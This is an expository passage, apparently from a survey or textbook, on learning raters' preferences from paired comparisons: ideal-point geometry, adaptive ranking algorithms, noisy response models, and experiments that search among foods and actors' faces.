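With two features, two paired comparisons give two bisecting lines, which cut the plane into four regions, one for each pair of answers. Changing the metric tilts the lines, but there are still four regions, so no pair of answers can be evidence against any metric. Three lines make at most seven regions, but three yes-or-no answers can form eight patterns, so at least one pattern is impossible. Which pattern is impossible depends on the metric, so the raters' answers start to give information about the metric at the third comparison.

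The exception that Wang and colleagues found for options in low-dimensional subspaces depends on analyzing one family of options at a time. Suppose a set of answers differ only in length, so they lie on one line in the space. A rater's ideal point may be far from this line, but her distance from the line adds the same amount to her squared distance from each answer, so she chooses among them as if her ideal point were on the line. A researcher can treat the family as a one-dimensional problem, repeat this with other families, and combine the results into the full metric. A family with *r* dimensions needs only *r* + 1 exact measurements from each rater.

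The total work is still large. Each line gives only one of the *D* numbers in the metric, so ten features require at least 55 lines. In simulations with ten features and 80 lines, two comparisons per rater were enough for good results, as long as many raters answered questions about each line. Wang and colleagues tested the method only on artificial data.

With plain yes-or-no answers, the method also relies on raters' inconsistency. On a single line, a perfectly consistent rater picks whichever option is on her side of the midpoint between the two, however much that feature matters to her. The researcher can therefore use her answers to locate her ideal point, but not to estimate the feature's weight. The weight can be estimated only from how often raters waver, assuming they waver more when the difference matters less. This is Thurstone's idea again, but it could mislead here, because raters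 might also waver about a feature that matters a great deal to them but is hard to judge, such as an answer's accuracy.

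## Ranking many options with few adaptive questions

Once we know where the options lie on a line, we can find a rater's ranking by binary search. In the earlier example, options A, B, C and D are at 0, 2, 3 and 7, and the rater is at 4. We first ask her to compare B and C, whose midpoint, 2.5, is the third of the six midpoints. She prefers C, so her ideal point is to the right of 2.5. She then prefers B to D, which puts her to the left of 4.5, and D to A, which puts her to the right of 3.5. Every ideal point between 3.5 and 4.5 gives the ranking CBDA, so three questions settle all six comparisons.

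Each of these questions is an *adaptive query*, because the questioner chose it based on the earlier answers. The number of questions a method needs is its *query complexity*. Conitzer (2014) proves in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that binary search over the midpoints takes at most 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ questions (the brackets mean rounding up), which is 14 for 100 options.

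Ranking many options with few questions requires knowing their positions. If the questioner knows only the order of the options, Conitzer's best method takes up to 105 questions for 100 options. No method can do much better, because there are 2<sup>99</sup> possible single-peaked rankings and it takes 99 answers to tell them apart. When the positions are unknown, the worst-case average is at least 50 questions per rater, however many raters there are.

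In two or more dimensions, this simple binary search doesn't work because the cells don't lie in a row, so there is no middle one to start from. Jamieson and Nowak found a method that still needs very few questions on average.

### Asking only what is still open

The method assumes that the questioner knows the options' coordinates, that the rater ranks options by their distance from an ideal point in the same space, and that she answers every question consistently with that ranking.

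The questioner puts the options in random order and adds them to the ranking one at a time. For each pair made up of the new option and one already added, the questioner checks whether the bisecting hyperplane cuts the region where the ideal point could still be. If it does, either answer is possible, so the questioner asks the rater. Otherwise, the whole region is on one side of the hyperplane, and the questioner fills in the answer without asking.

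For example, suppose four answers have these coordinates for detail and warmth: A (0, 0), B (4, 0), C (0, 4) and D (6, 2). The rater's ideal point is (1, 0.5), which the questioner doesn't know. She prefers A to B, so her ideal detail is below 2. She prefers A to C, so her ideal warmth is also below 2. Either B or C could still be second, so the questioner asks her to compare them, and she prefers B.

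The questioner next adds D to the ranking. A rater with ideal detail *x* and ideal warmth *y* prefers D to A only if 3*x* + *y* is more than 10. But *x* and *y* are both below 2, so 3*x* + *y* is below 8, and she must prefer A. She would prefer D to B only if *x* + *y* were more than 6, which is also impossible. The questioner still has to ask about C and D, and she prefers C, which completes the ranking ABCD. Before that answer, an ordinary sorting method could not have placed B above D, because she had not yet compared D with any other option.

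A computer can quickly check whether any ideal point fits a set of answers. For each new pair, it runs this check twice, adding a different possible answer to the rater's earlier answers each time. The pair is open if an ideal point fits in both cases. With 100 options, the computer may have to test all 4,950 pairs, but the rater sees only the few that are open.

### Why so few questions stay open

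If all *Q*(*n*, *d*) possible rankings are equally likely, any method needs at least log<sub>2</sub> *Q*(*n*, *d*) questions on average. This bound grows like 2*d* log<sub>2</sub> *n* and is 23.5 for 100 options in the plane.

To see how close the method comes to this limit, suppose the questioner has already ranked *k* options. A new option adds *k* hyperplanes, and we saw that each one cuts *Q*(*k*, *d* − 1) of the *Q*(*k*, *d*) existing cells. If every cell is equally likely to hold the ideal point, the chance that a given comparison with the new option is open is

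$$\frac{Q(k,d-1)}{Q(k,d)}\approx\frac{k^{2d-2}/\left(2^{d-1}(d-1)!\right)}{k^{2d}/\left(2^{d}\,d!\right)}=\frac{2d}{k^2}.$$

After nine options in the plane, for instance, each new line cuts 37 of the 583 cells, so it has about a 6% chance of cutting the rater's cell. The tenth option adds nine such lines, so it should need at most 0.57 questions on average. By the same calculation, the hundredth needs about 0.04, so 24 out of 25 raters could rank it without answering any questions about it.

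In general, the new option has *k* comparisons, each open with probability of order *d*/*k*², so it needs on the order of *d*/*k* questions. Adding 1/*k* over all the options up to *n* gives about the natural logarithm of *n*. The total is therefore a constant times *d* log *n*, which is Jamieson and Nowak's result. (The approximation fails for the first few options, when *k* is no larger than about 2*d*. The questioner has to sort these in the ordinary way, which takes on the order of *d* log *d* questions.)

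This argument assumes, not quite correctly, that the cells are equally likely at every stage. If they were, adding up the exact fractions for 100 options in the plane would give an average of at most 21 questions, which is below the 23.5 that any method needs. When all the final rankings are equally likely, the earlier cells can't be, because a large cell usually contains more of the final rankings than a small one. New hyperplanes are also more likely to cut a large cell. Jamieson and Nowak average over which options come first, but this doesn't remove the problem.

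For most layouts, the correction probably changes only the constant, but it can matter more for extreme ones. If the options are on a line at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the chance that a comparison is open falls like 1/*k* instead of 1/*k*², and the average number of questions grows like the square of log *n*. This is still far fewer questions than sorting needs.

### Random questions

Even with the right model, a questioner who picks pairs at random without looking at the answers can ask many questions and still not determine the ranking. The ranking is certain only when the answers have ruled out every other cell, including those next to the rater's own. Two adjacent cells differ only on the pair whose hyperplane separates them, so the questioner must ask about that pair to tell them apart.

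Every cell has at least *d* such walls. If there are *N* pairs and the questioner asks about *m* of them at random, the chance of including *d* particular pairs is

$$\binom{m}{d}\bigg/\binom{N}{d},$$

or roughly (*m*/*N*)<sup>*d*</sup>. With 100 options in the plane, asking about half of the 4,950 pairs therefore settles the ranking with probability at most one quarter. For a 90% chance, the questioner would need about 4,700 pairs.

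Most cells have more than two walls, so the true chances are lower. Each of the 4,950 lines has 4,852 pieces, and each piece is a wall of two cells, so the 12,092,026 cells have an average of 3.97 walls. If someone guessed a rater's ranking correctly, about four questions would usually be enough to confirm it. Someone choosing questions at random would have trouble finding those four among thousands of pairs.

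This is a weakness only if we need the exact ranking. A hundred random questions would typically leave perhaps a few thousand of the 12 million rankings possible, and most of those would be similar to the right one. Adaptive questions are much better for finding the exact ranking, but their advantage is smaller when an approximate one is good enough.

### Layouts that need many questions

Jamieson and Nowak's bound applies to the average number of questions when all rankings are equally likely, and some raters need far more. Suppose the options lie almost on a circle around the rater, each slightly farther from her than the previous one and nearly opposite it. Her cell, the set of ideal points that produce her ranking, is then a tiny polygon with *n* − 1 sides, one for each pair of consecutive options in the ranking. She has to answer a question about every side, so she needs at least *n*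 − 1 questions, even if the questioner correctly guesses the whole ranking in advance. Such layouts exist in every dimension from two upwards.

A rater like this is almost indifferent between all the options. If the options are policies arranged around a political centre, many moderate voters might be in roughly her position. Real raters won't be spread evenly over the cells, so an average over cells may differ from the average over people.

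Even the worst case takes fewer questions than ordinary sorting. In 1976, Michael Fredman showed how to use a list of possible rankings to sort with fewer comparisons. Ordinary sorting inserts one option at a time, starting each insertion with a comparison in the middle of the list. Fredman's method also inserts one option at a time, but it chooses the comparison that divides the remaining rankings as evenly as possible. If most of them put the new option near the top, the first comparison is with an option near the top. Each insertion wastes at most about two questions, so the total is at most log<sub>2</sub> *Q*(*n*, *d*) + 2*n*. For 100 options in the plane, this is 224, compared with 573 for ordinary sorting.

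Kane, Lovett and Moran (2018), in *Generalized comparison trees for point-location problems*, state that Fredman's bound is of order *n* + *d* log *n* when the sorting values come from a *d*-dimensional space. Some raters need *n* − 1 questions, so when *d* is small, no method that compares only the given options can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

### Asking about other things

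A questioner who can ask about options outside the given set may be able to avoid the worst case. Finding which cell contains a hidden point is an old problem in computational geometry called *point location*. In its usual form, the hyperplanes can be anywhere, and the questioner may ask which side of any hyperplane the point is on, even one that isn't on the list. To ask a rater about an unlisted hyperplane, the questioner would have to make up two new options with that hyperplane as the boundary between them.

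With this freedom, the layout of the hyperplanes hardly affects the number of questions needed. A 1993 method by Stefan Meiser needed on the order of *d*<sup>5</sup> log *n* questions for *n* hyperplanes in any arrangement. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, reduced this to *d* log² *d* log *n* with a small chance of error, which is close to the minimum of *d* log *n*. In our problem, *n* options give *n*(*n* − 1)/2 hyperplanes, one bisecting each pair, but this only about doubles the logarithm.

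Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) object in *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data* that made-up questions are often unrealistic. In a 1992 experiment, Eric Baum and Kevin Lang found that examples invented by a machine could be meaningless to the people who had to label them. An AI system can write a new answer that makes sense, but it is harder to write one with exactly the right detail and warmth and no other differences. If the new answer's coordinates are inaccurate, the question is about a different hyperplane from the intended one.

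If the questioner can use only the hyperplanes on a given list, and they can be anywhere, it may be necessary to ask about every one, even in the plane. Bisecting hyperplanes avoid this worst case because preferences are transitive, which is also why ordinary sorting never needs all 4,950 pairwise answers to rank 100 options.

Black and colleagues also study an easier case, which suits raters who accept or reject single answers instead of comparing two. Suppose a rater accepts every answer in which one feature exceeds some threshold, but we know neither the feature nor the threshold. A separate binary search for each of *d* features would take on the order of *d* log *n* questions. Their algorithm combines the searches and needs on the order of *d* + log *n* questions. This rater has no ideal point, so the result is useful mainly when more of a feature is better.

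Another approach is to ask raters to compare the strengths of their preferences, with questions such as "Do you prefer A to B more strongly than you prefer C to D?" In an ideal-point model, we can measure the strength of a preference for A over B by the difference between their squared distances from the rater. Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017) analysed a general version of this question in *Active classification with comparison queries*, and proved that the number of questions grows about as slowly as log *n* if the coordinates have limited precision, or if the hidden point isn't extremely close to a boundary. Without such conditions, these questions may not help at all.

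Kane, Lovett and Moran removed the conditions by also allowing questions about ratios, such as "Is your first preference at least three times as strong as your second?" Their method works for any layout and needs on the order of *d*⁴ log *d* log *n* questions. The factor *d*⁴ is 16 in two dimensions and 10,000 in ten, so the result is mostly of theoretical interest. They suggest that comparing scores out of ten gives a rough version of this information, but that would bring back the calibration problem that paired comparisons were supposed to avoid.

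### When the rater makes mistakes

The basic algorithm cannot recover from a wrong answer. After one, it searches for the ideal point on the wrong side of a hyperplane and never asks a question that could expose the mistake, because the answers to all such questions already seem settled. If a rater is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that she answers all 40 questions in a session correctly is 1.5%.

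If the rater's mistakes are independent, even when the same question is repeated, she can be asked each question several times and the majority answer used. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) explains that taking the majority of about log *n* answers to each comparison makes all the results correct with high probability. For the rater who is wrong 10% of the time, asking each of 40 questions nine times gives a 96% chance of getting every majority right. Repeating the questions in Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm this way raises the number of questions from the order of *d* log *n* to the order of *d* log² *n*.

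But raters remember what they said, and many mistakes have a lasting cause. A rater who misunderstands an answer about household cleaners will probably misunderstand it again. If a rater gives the same wrong answer every time a question is repeated, that is a *persistent error*, and asking nine times is no better than asking once.

Jamieson and Nowak's solution is to get evidence about a pair from comparisons with other options. To check whether a rater prefers A to B, the questioner can compare both with a third option, C. If she prefers A to C and C to B, that counts as a vote for A, and if she prefers B to C and C to A, it counts as a vote for B. Any other pair of answers counts for neither.

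Suppose her true ranking is A, C, B, and each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, independently of her answers about other pairs. Then C gives a correct vote 81% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time, so a few such votes are very reliable. But if C ranks above or below both A and B, right and wrong votes are equally likely, at 9% each. Only options between A and B provide evidence, and there are none when A and B are neighbours in the ranking.

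This is why perfect sorting is impossible with persistent errors when the questioner has no geometry to rely on. In *An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults*, Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues (2025) give an algorithm for the case where each comparison is wrong with the same probability, below one quarter. With high probability, it puts every option within order log *n* places of its true position. The total displacement is on the order of *n*. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor. The algorithm takes on the order of *n* log *n* steps, the same as sorting without errors.

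Ailon (2011), in *Active Learning Ranking from Pairwise Preferences with Almost Optimal Query Complexity*, makes no assumption about where the inconsistencies come from. The algorithm looks for a ranking that disagrees with as few of the rater's answers as possible, even if those answers are cyclic (A over B, B over C, C over A). It gets close to the best such ranking with about *n* questions, up to powers of log *n*. This is a good fallback for a questioner who doubts that the geometric model fits the rater, but it loses most of the saving in questions that the geometry provides.

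If the ideal-point model holds, it can correct many errors that votes cannot. A ranking of 100 options has 99 pairs of neighbours. Without geometry, a persistent error on any of these pairs cannot be corrected, and with a 10% error rate, the chance of no such error is about 0.003%. In the plane, only about four of the pairs form walls of the rater's cell, and her other answers can settle the rest by showing where her ideal point is. For a cell with four walls, the chance of no error on any wall is 66%.

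If she gives a wrong answer on a wall, the adjacent ranking fits her answers better than the true one, even if she has answered all 4,950 questions. But that ranking differs from the true one on only one pair, so the error is small. Even with the advantage of geometry, the questioner must ask more than the minimum number of questions for correct answers to outweigh wrong ones.

Assuming a fixed error rate probably makes adaptive questioning look more accurate than it is. As the region around the ideal point shrinks, the remaining pairs become closer to ties for the rater, and we would expect her to answer these least consistently. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) assume that people's answers are unreliable both when two options are almost identical and when they are so different that there is little common ground for comparing them.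 They do not test this assumption directly.

If they are right, making up new options has another advantage. Each hyperplane is the boundary between infinitely many pairs of options, some close together and some far apart, but a fixed list may contain only one of those pairs. A questioner who can write new options can choose a pair that is different enough to tell apart but similar enough to compare, without changing what the answer reveals about the ideal point.

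### The experiments

Jamieson and Nowak first tested the basic algorithm on simulated raters who satisfied both assumptions. With 100 options, it never needed more than twice the theoretical minimum number of questions. In two dimensions, that means at most 47 questions, about a twelfth of what ordinary sorting may need. This is good evidence that the gap in the proof doesn't matter much for ordinary layouts. But the simulated raters had ideal points by construction, so the results tell us nothing about real people.

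They then tried the version for persistent errors on human judgements of 100 audio signals. Listeners had judged similarity rather than preference, so the task was to rank signals by their similarity to a given signal, which took the place of the ideal point. The table gives the share of pairs that the algorithm asked about and two error rates, each the share of pairs on which a ranking disagreed with the listeners' judgements. Random guessing would have an error rate of about 0.5.

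| Dimensions | Pairs asked about | Error of the algorithm's ranking | Error of the embedding's own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.5% | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 18.5% | 0.29 | 0.21 |

Comparing 14.5% of the 4,950 pairs takes about 718 questions, and comparing 18.5% takes about 916. Both are far fewer than asking about every pair, but ordinary sorting needs at most 573. The comparison with sorting isn't entirely fair, because sorting has no protection against errors. Still, most of the saving that the theory promises for a perfectly consistent rater had disappeared.

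The last column matters more for the ideal-point model because it measures how well the embedding matched the listeners' judgements before the algorithm had to infer anything from a limited number of answers. The embedding put more than a fifth of the pairs in the wrong order. In two dimensions, it accounted for 0.23 of the total error of 0.31, and the algorithm added 0.08. Asking more questions could bring the algorithm's ranking closer to the embedding's, but the embedding's ranking was a mediocre match for the listeners' judgements.

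Adding a third dimension reduced the embedding's error by only 0.02 and required about 200 more questions. Perhaps the listeners used many more than three qualities, or did not judge similarity by anything like straight-line distance. They may also have been inconsistent, in which case no embedding could have matched all their judgements. The error rates alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

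## Locating the ideal point from noisy answers

The algorithms described so far produce a ranking, so they can stop once they have narrowed the ideal point down to one cell. Often the point itself is more useful, because we can use it to predict how the rater would rank new answers, as long as we can place those answers on the map.

Estimating a point also makes it easier to deal with mistaken answers, which Jamieson and Nowak's basic algorithm cannot undo. The questioner can give each position a probability instead of ruling positions out, then shift probability towards the positions that better fit each new answer. Calculating the resulting distribution, called the *posterior*, requires a *response model*, which gives the probability of each answer for each possible position of the ideal point.

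### How often a rater picks the closer option

A common response model takes the Bradley–Terry formula and replaces the scores with squared distances. Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019), in *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, an earlier paper by the first author of the colour study, write the chance that a rater at *w* chooses option *p* over option *q* as

$$P(p \succ q)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-k\left(\|w-q\|^2-\|w-p\|^2\right)}}.$$

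The number *k* sets how reliable the rater is. If *k* is 0, she answers at random, and as *k* grows, she comes closer to always picking the nearer option.

The difference in squared distances equals 2‖*p* − *q*‖ times the rater's distance from the bisecting hyperplane, counted as negative if she is on *q*'s side. So with a fixed *k*, she is more reliable when she is farther from the boundary, and also when the two options are farther apart. The second effect is debatable, and Canal and colleagues allow for three versions:

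- *constant*, where *k* is the same number *k*<sub>0</sub> for every pair
- *normalised*, where *k* is *k*<sub>0</sub>/(2‖*p* − *q*‖), so that only her distance from the boundary matters
- *decaying*, where *k* is *k*<sub>0</sub>*e*<sup>−2‖*p* − *q*‖</sup>, so that very different options become hard to compare

The table shows how often a rater one unit from the boundary picks the closer option. Each version uses the value of *k*<sub>0</sub> that makes this rate 88% when the options are 0.5 apart.

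| Distance between options | Constant | Normalised | Decaying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 88% | 71% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| 2 | over 99.9% | 88% | 60% |

A questioner who assumes the constant version will keep asking about the most widely separated pairs on the list, because their answers seem almost free of error. Chumbalov, Maystre and Grossglauser (2019), in *Scalable and Efficient Comparison-based Search without Features*, reject the constant version for this reason and use a normalised version, with a normal curve in place of the logistic one. Under the decaying version, raters are most reliable for any given boundary when the options are exactly 0.5 apart, whatever *k*<sub>0</sub> is. This is a weakness because the scale of a map is arbitrary, so there is no reason for the best distance to be 0.5 on every map.

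### An ideal point that wanders

Psychologists added randomness to unfolding models long before this. *Probabilistic, multidimensional unfolding analysis* (Zinnes and Griggs, 1974) treated positions on the map as random instead of fixed. *A New Stochastic Multidimensional Unfolding Model* (DeSarbo, De Soete and Eliashberg, 1987) introduced another probabilistic method for consumers' choices between brands.

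In *The wandering ideal point model* (1986), De Soete, Carroll and DeSarbo proposed that the rater always picks the option closer to her ideal point, but that this point moves a little from one question to the next. If the movement is normally distributed and equal in all directions, her reliability depends only on how far the point's average position is from the boundary, as in the normalised version.

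The wandering model allows a pattern that the constant version rules out. Suppose a rater's ideal length averages 172 words, with a standard deviation of 30. She prefers 220 words to 240 whenever her ideal is below 230 (97% of the time). She prefers 240 words to 100 whenever her ideal is above 170 (53% of the time), and 220 words to 100 whenever it is above 160 (66% of the time).

In the constant version, every option has a fixed utility for her. Since she usually prefers 220 words to 240 and 240 to 100, she would have to prefer 220 to 100 at least 97% of the time, the rate of the stronger of those two preferences. This property is *strong stochastic transitivity*. De Soete and colleagues showed that their model implies only moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires her to prefer 220 to 100 at least 53% of the time, the rate of the weaker preference. The moderate kind seems more realistic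 here, because it is easier to choose between two answers that are too long by different amounts than between one that is too long and one that is too short.

### One answer at a time

Suppose a rater's ideal point is at 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 on a line, and the questioner considers all five equally likely. The questioner asks her to compare option *p* at 1 with option *q* at 3, using the constant version with *k* = 0.5. She chooses *p*.

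| Ideal point | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Chance of choosing *p* | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Product of the two | 0.196 | 0.176 | 0.100 | 0.024 | 0.004 |
| Probability after | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 0.5, so dividing each by 0.5 gives the posterior in the last row. The usual estimate of the ideal point is the posterior's average, which has moved from 2 to 0.92, while the standard deviation has fallen from 1.41 to 0.92. The positions at 3 and 4 are now unlikely, but later answers can still make them more likely.

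If the questioner repeats the question and the rater now chooses *q*, the probabilities become 0.04, 0.21, 0.50, 0.21 and 0.04. The two answers contradict each other, but together they are still informative, because a rater is most likely to change her mind when she is near the boundary. (This assumes that her mistakes are independent, so it doesn't apply to persistent errors.)

With several dimensions, there are too many positions to list, so the computer draws a random sample of positions from the posterior. This works well for the logistic model because the posterior is *log-concave*, meaning its logarithm never curves upwards. The posterior therefore has a single peak, and the sampling can't get stuck on the wrong one.

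### Random pairs, and pairs that close in

*As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) studies how many answers it takes to find the ideal point to a given accuracy. It starts with a questioner who makes up pairs at random and a rater who makes no mistakes. The rater's ideal point lies within a distance *R* of the centre of a *d*-dimensional map. The questioner draws both options from a normal distribution around the centre, with a variance of 2*R*²/*d* on each coordinate.

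They proved that, ignoring logarithmic factors, on the order of *dR*/*ε* questions are enough to locate every possible rater to within *ε* with high probability. The number grows as 1/*ε* because a random boundary has only about an *ε*/*R* chance of passing between two points *ε* apart. If the options are spread too narrowly, all the boundaries pass close to the centre, and the answers give little information about how far out the rater is. If they are spread too widely, most boundaries miss the region where the rater could be. In simulations with 50 pairs in the plane, the estimates were best when the spread was close to the value derived from the theory.

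No other set of questions fixed in advance can do much better. Massimino and Davenport proved that any set of fewer than

$$\frac{2}{e}\cdot\frac{dR}{\varepsilon}$$

questions leaves two possible ideal points at least *ε* apart that give all the same answers. To locate every rater to within a tenth of *R*, the questioner therefore needs at least 15 questions in the plane and 74 in ten dimensions.

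These results describe how the number of questions grows, but they are too loose for choosing how many to ask. With the constants in the proof, the guarantee for random pairs in the plane requires about 230,000 questions to reach this accuracy with 90% probability, while the lower limit is 15. The number actually needed is presumably much closer to 15.

The number of questions needed grows much more slowly with accuracy if the questioner adapts to earlier answers. Massimino and Davenport's scheme asks a batch of random questions, estimates the ideal point, and then draws the next batch around that estimate with half the spread. Each batch halves the remaining uncertainty and needs about the same number of questions, on the order of *d* log *d*. Making the estimate ten times more accurate takes ten times as many questions if they are fixed in advance, but only three or four extra batches with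 this scheme.

The scheme can go wrong if the batches are too small. In three-dimensional simulations, splitting a small total number of questions into more batches made the estimates worse, because a poor early estimate put the later questions in the wrong place. With enough questions in total, the improvement was exponential. The scheme also requires new options in arbitrary positions. If the list of options is fixed, Massimino and Davenport suggest using the listed options closest to the required positions.

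Their proof for the adaptive scheme assumes perfect answers. For random pairs, they also proved that the error in the estimate stays proportional to the share of wrong answers, even if an adversary picks which answers to reverse. The constant is again too large to be useful, because the error bound is larger than the whole region once more than about 0.2% of the answers are wrong. But in their simulations with 1,000 pairs in five dimensions, and with the errors placed on the pairs farthest from the ideal point, the estimate held up until about 17% of the answers were wrong and then quickly got worse.

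### Choosing the most informative question

Massimino and Davenport's scheme allows for errors when it estimates the point, but not when it chooses the questions. Canal and colleagues do both with the posterior. Their starting point is a standard rule, which is to ask the question with the highest expected *information gain*. This is

$$H(\text{answer}) - \text{average of } H(\text{answer given } w),$$

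where *H* is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer in bits, and the average is over the posterior. The first term is high when the questioner can't predict the answer. The second is low when the rater herself would be sure of it. A good question needs both.

In the worked example, the question about options at 1 and 3 had a gain of 0.54 bits, which is the first term of 1 bit minus the second of 0.46. Options at 1.9 and 2.1 have the same midpoint, but the gain is only about 0.01 bits because the rater would be almost guessing. Options at 2.5 and 4.5 are as far apart as the original pair, but the gain is only 0.34 bits because the questioner already knows she will probably choose 2.5.

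Information gain is slow to calculate for a long list of options. Each candidate pair requires a calculation over the whole sample of positions, and 10,000 options form almost 50 million pairs. Canal and colleagues therefore looked for simpler rules for choosing questions similar to those chosen by information gain.

Their first rule, *equiprobable, max-variance*, ranks questions higher when the rater is equally likely to choose either answer and the boundary cuts across the direction in which the ideal point is most uncertain. If the questioner already knows how warm a rater likes her answers but not how detailed, the rule selects two answers that differ in detail, with the boundary in the middle of the range she might plausibly prefer.

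Canal and colleagues proved how quickly this rule shrinks the posterior. They measured its size by the geometric mean of its variances along its main axes. If the questioner can make up any pair, the expected number of questions needed to bring this below *ε* is at most of the order of

$$d\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{d^2}{\varepsilon\,k_{\min}^2}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon},$$

where *k*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest reliability of any question asked. The first term matches the best that any method can do. The second is the price of unreliable answers, and it disappears if the rater is perfectly consistent. With noise it soon dominates, because a tenfold reduction in *ε* then takes more than ten times as many questions. A small posterior by this measure can still be long and thin, leaving the ideal point uncertain in one direction. The rule guards against this by always cutting the widest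 direction, but the proof does not cover the error in the estimate itself.

This rule still has to average over the sample for every pair, so it is no faster than calculating information gain. Its successor, *mean-cut, max-variance*, requires the boundary to pass through the posterior mean instead of requiring equal chances. This is a good substitute because any flat cut through the mean of a log-concave distribution leaves at least 1/*e*, or 37%, of the probability on each side, so a reliable rater's answer is never very predictable. The computer needs to calculate the mean and variances only once per question, which reduces the work from roughly 200 million steps to under a million for 1,000 sampled positions and 50,000 candidate pairs in four dimensions.

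### A limit that no questioner can beat

Canal and colleagues also proved a limit for every possible way of choosing questions and estimating the point. If the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in a cube with sides of length 1, the mean squared error after *i* questions is at least

$$\frac{d\,2^{-2i/d}}{2\pi e}.$$

Each answer provides at most one bit of information, and halving the uncertainty in all *d* coordinates of the ideal point takes *d* bits.

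After ten questions in two dimensions, the lower limit on mean squared error is about 0.0001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 1% of the cube's side. In ten dimensions it is about 0.15, or a typical error of 38%. Guessing the centre of the cube before asking any questions gives a mean squared error of 0.17 in two dimensions and 0.83 in ten. So ten questions can locate the ideal point closely in two dimensions, but in ten dimensions the estimate is still rough even with perfect questions and answers. Reaching 0.0001 in ten dimensions would take at least 62 questions.

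The limit does not account for wrong answers, so real questioners will do worse. Canal and colleagues suspect that a sharper proof would include a penalty for noise.

### The food experiments

To test their rules, Canal and colleagues used a map of 10,000 foods that they built from 958,479 human similarity judgements. Each simulated rater had a random ideal point on the map and answered 80 questions with logistic noise. The researchers ran 50 trials for each method and tried maps with between 3 and 12 dimensions.

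Both new rules did about as well as maximising information gain. All three clearly beat random questions, Massimino and Davenport's scheme, and a version of Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm that repeats each question and takes the majority answer. They also produced better rankings of 15 randomly chosen foods than Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm, which was designed for ranking. The mean-cut rule therefore seems the sensible default, since it also takes little computation.

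Random questions also beat both older adaptive methods, which was less expected. The method that asked random questions used the posterior to estimate the ideal point, and the older methods did not. With noisy answers, using the answers well apparently mattered more than choosing the questions cleverly.

The same pattern appeared when the algorithms used the wrong response model. In one test, they used logistic noise and the decaying version of *k*, while the simulated raters followed the normalised version with normally distributed noise. Every method did worse, but their order stayed the same. This shows that the rules can tolerate some error about how reliable raters are, but the test didn't cover misspecified preferences, since every simulated rater still had an ideal point on the map. The researchers also estimated the noise level from the similarity judgements, but people may be more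 or less consistent about which food they would rather eat than about which two foods are alike.

### Finding a face without a map

Chumbalov and colleagues tried a similar method on real people, but for search rather than preference. In place of an ideal point, the user has a target in mind, such as the face of an actor whose name she can't remember, and she repeatedly picks the picture on the screen that looks most like it.

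Their algorithm, GaussSearch, approximates the posterior by a normal distribution, which needs only an average and a table of variances and covariances. They proved that, among boundaries through the average, the most informative one is perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. The mean-cut rule also looks for this boundary. To turn the boundary into a pair, the algorithm draws a random point from the posterior, reflects it across the boundary, and shows the user the object closest to each of the two points. Because it doesn't compare all the pairs, it runs quickly even with 100,000 objects.

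In simulations in five dimensions with about 10% wrong answers, GaussSearch needed an average of 6.7 questions to find one of 50 objects and 8.5 to find one of 100. Maximising information gain needed 4.9 and 6.5, but was too slow for longer lists. These counts are slightly lower than a real questioner would need, because the simulation stopped as soon as the target was the most probable object. A real questioner does not know the target, so would not know to stop then. The target also sometimes came out on top by luck, since picking out one of 50 objects takes 5.6 bits, more than 4.9 answers can provide.

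Chumbalov and colleagues then dropped the assumption that the map is known. Their system, Learn2Search, starts with no information about the objects and alternates between running searches and redrawing the map from all the answers so far. It represents each object by a small cloud instead of a point, with wider clouds for objects that have appeared in few comparisons. It gives less weight to answers about objects with uncertain positions. In simulated searches through collections of wines and songs, it eventually needed no more questions than a system that was given the true features.

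To test the system with people, the researchers collected photographs of 513 actors and put the system online. Visitors' searches produced just over 40,000 comparisons. Five people then searched for randomly chosen actors, using maps built from different numbers of these comparisons. Each screen showed four faces, and the user clicked the one most like the target.

With a map based on 1,000 comparisons, the searches took about as long as looking through the photographs at random, which requires an average of 64 screens. With about 10,000 comparisons, they took around two minutes, or about 24 screens at the typical pace of five seconds per screen. A perfect system with perfect users would need about five screens, because singling out one of 513 actors takes nine bits of information and a choice among four faces gives at most two. Actors who appeared in more comparisons were easier to find.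 Halle Berry appeared in 1,567 and Kumail Nanjiani in only 16.

So adaptive questioning can work with real people's answers and a map learned entirely from comparisons, though five people is a small sample. Finding a face is also easier to check than finding an ideal point, because the user recognises the target face when it appears, while a rater may never see an AI answer that matches their ideal.

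### How far apart the options should be

The rules so far determine where the boundary should go. They give little guidance on how far apart the two options should be, because this depends on which version of *k* is right. In May 2026, Nadagouda and colleagues proposed a response model intended to settle the matter. They assume that a rater judges her squared distance to each option with an error proportional to that squared distance. The chance that she chooses *p* is then the logistic function of

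$$\frac{\|w-q\|^2-\|w-p\|^2}{\sigma_0\sqrt{\|w-q\|^4+\|w-p\|^4}},$$

where a larger *σ*<sub>0</sub> means more noise.

Suppose a rater is one unit from the midpoint of two options on a line, and *σ*<sub>0</sub> is 0.3. She picks the closer option 71% of the time if the options are 0.2 apart, 97% if they are 2 apart, and 71% again if they are 20 apart. Doubling every distance on the map leaves these percentages unchanged, so this model, unlike the decaying version, has no fixed best distance.

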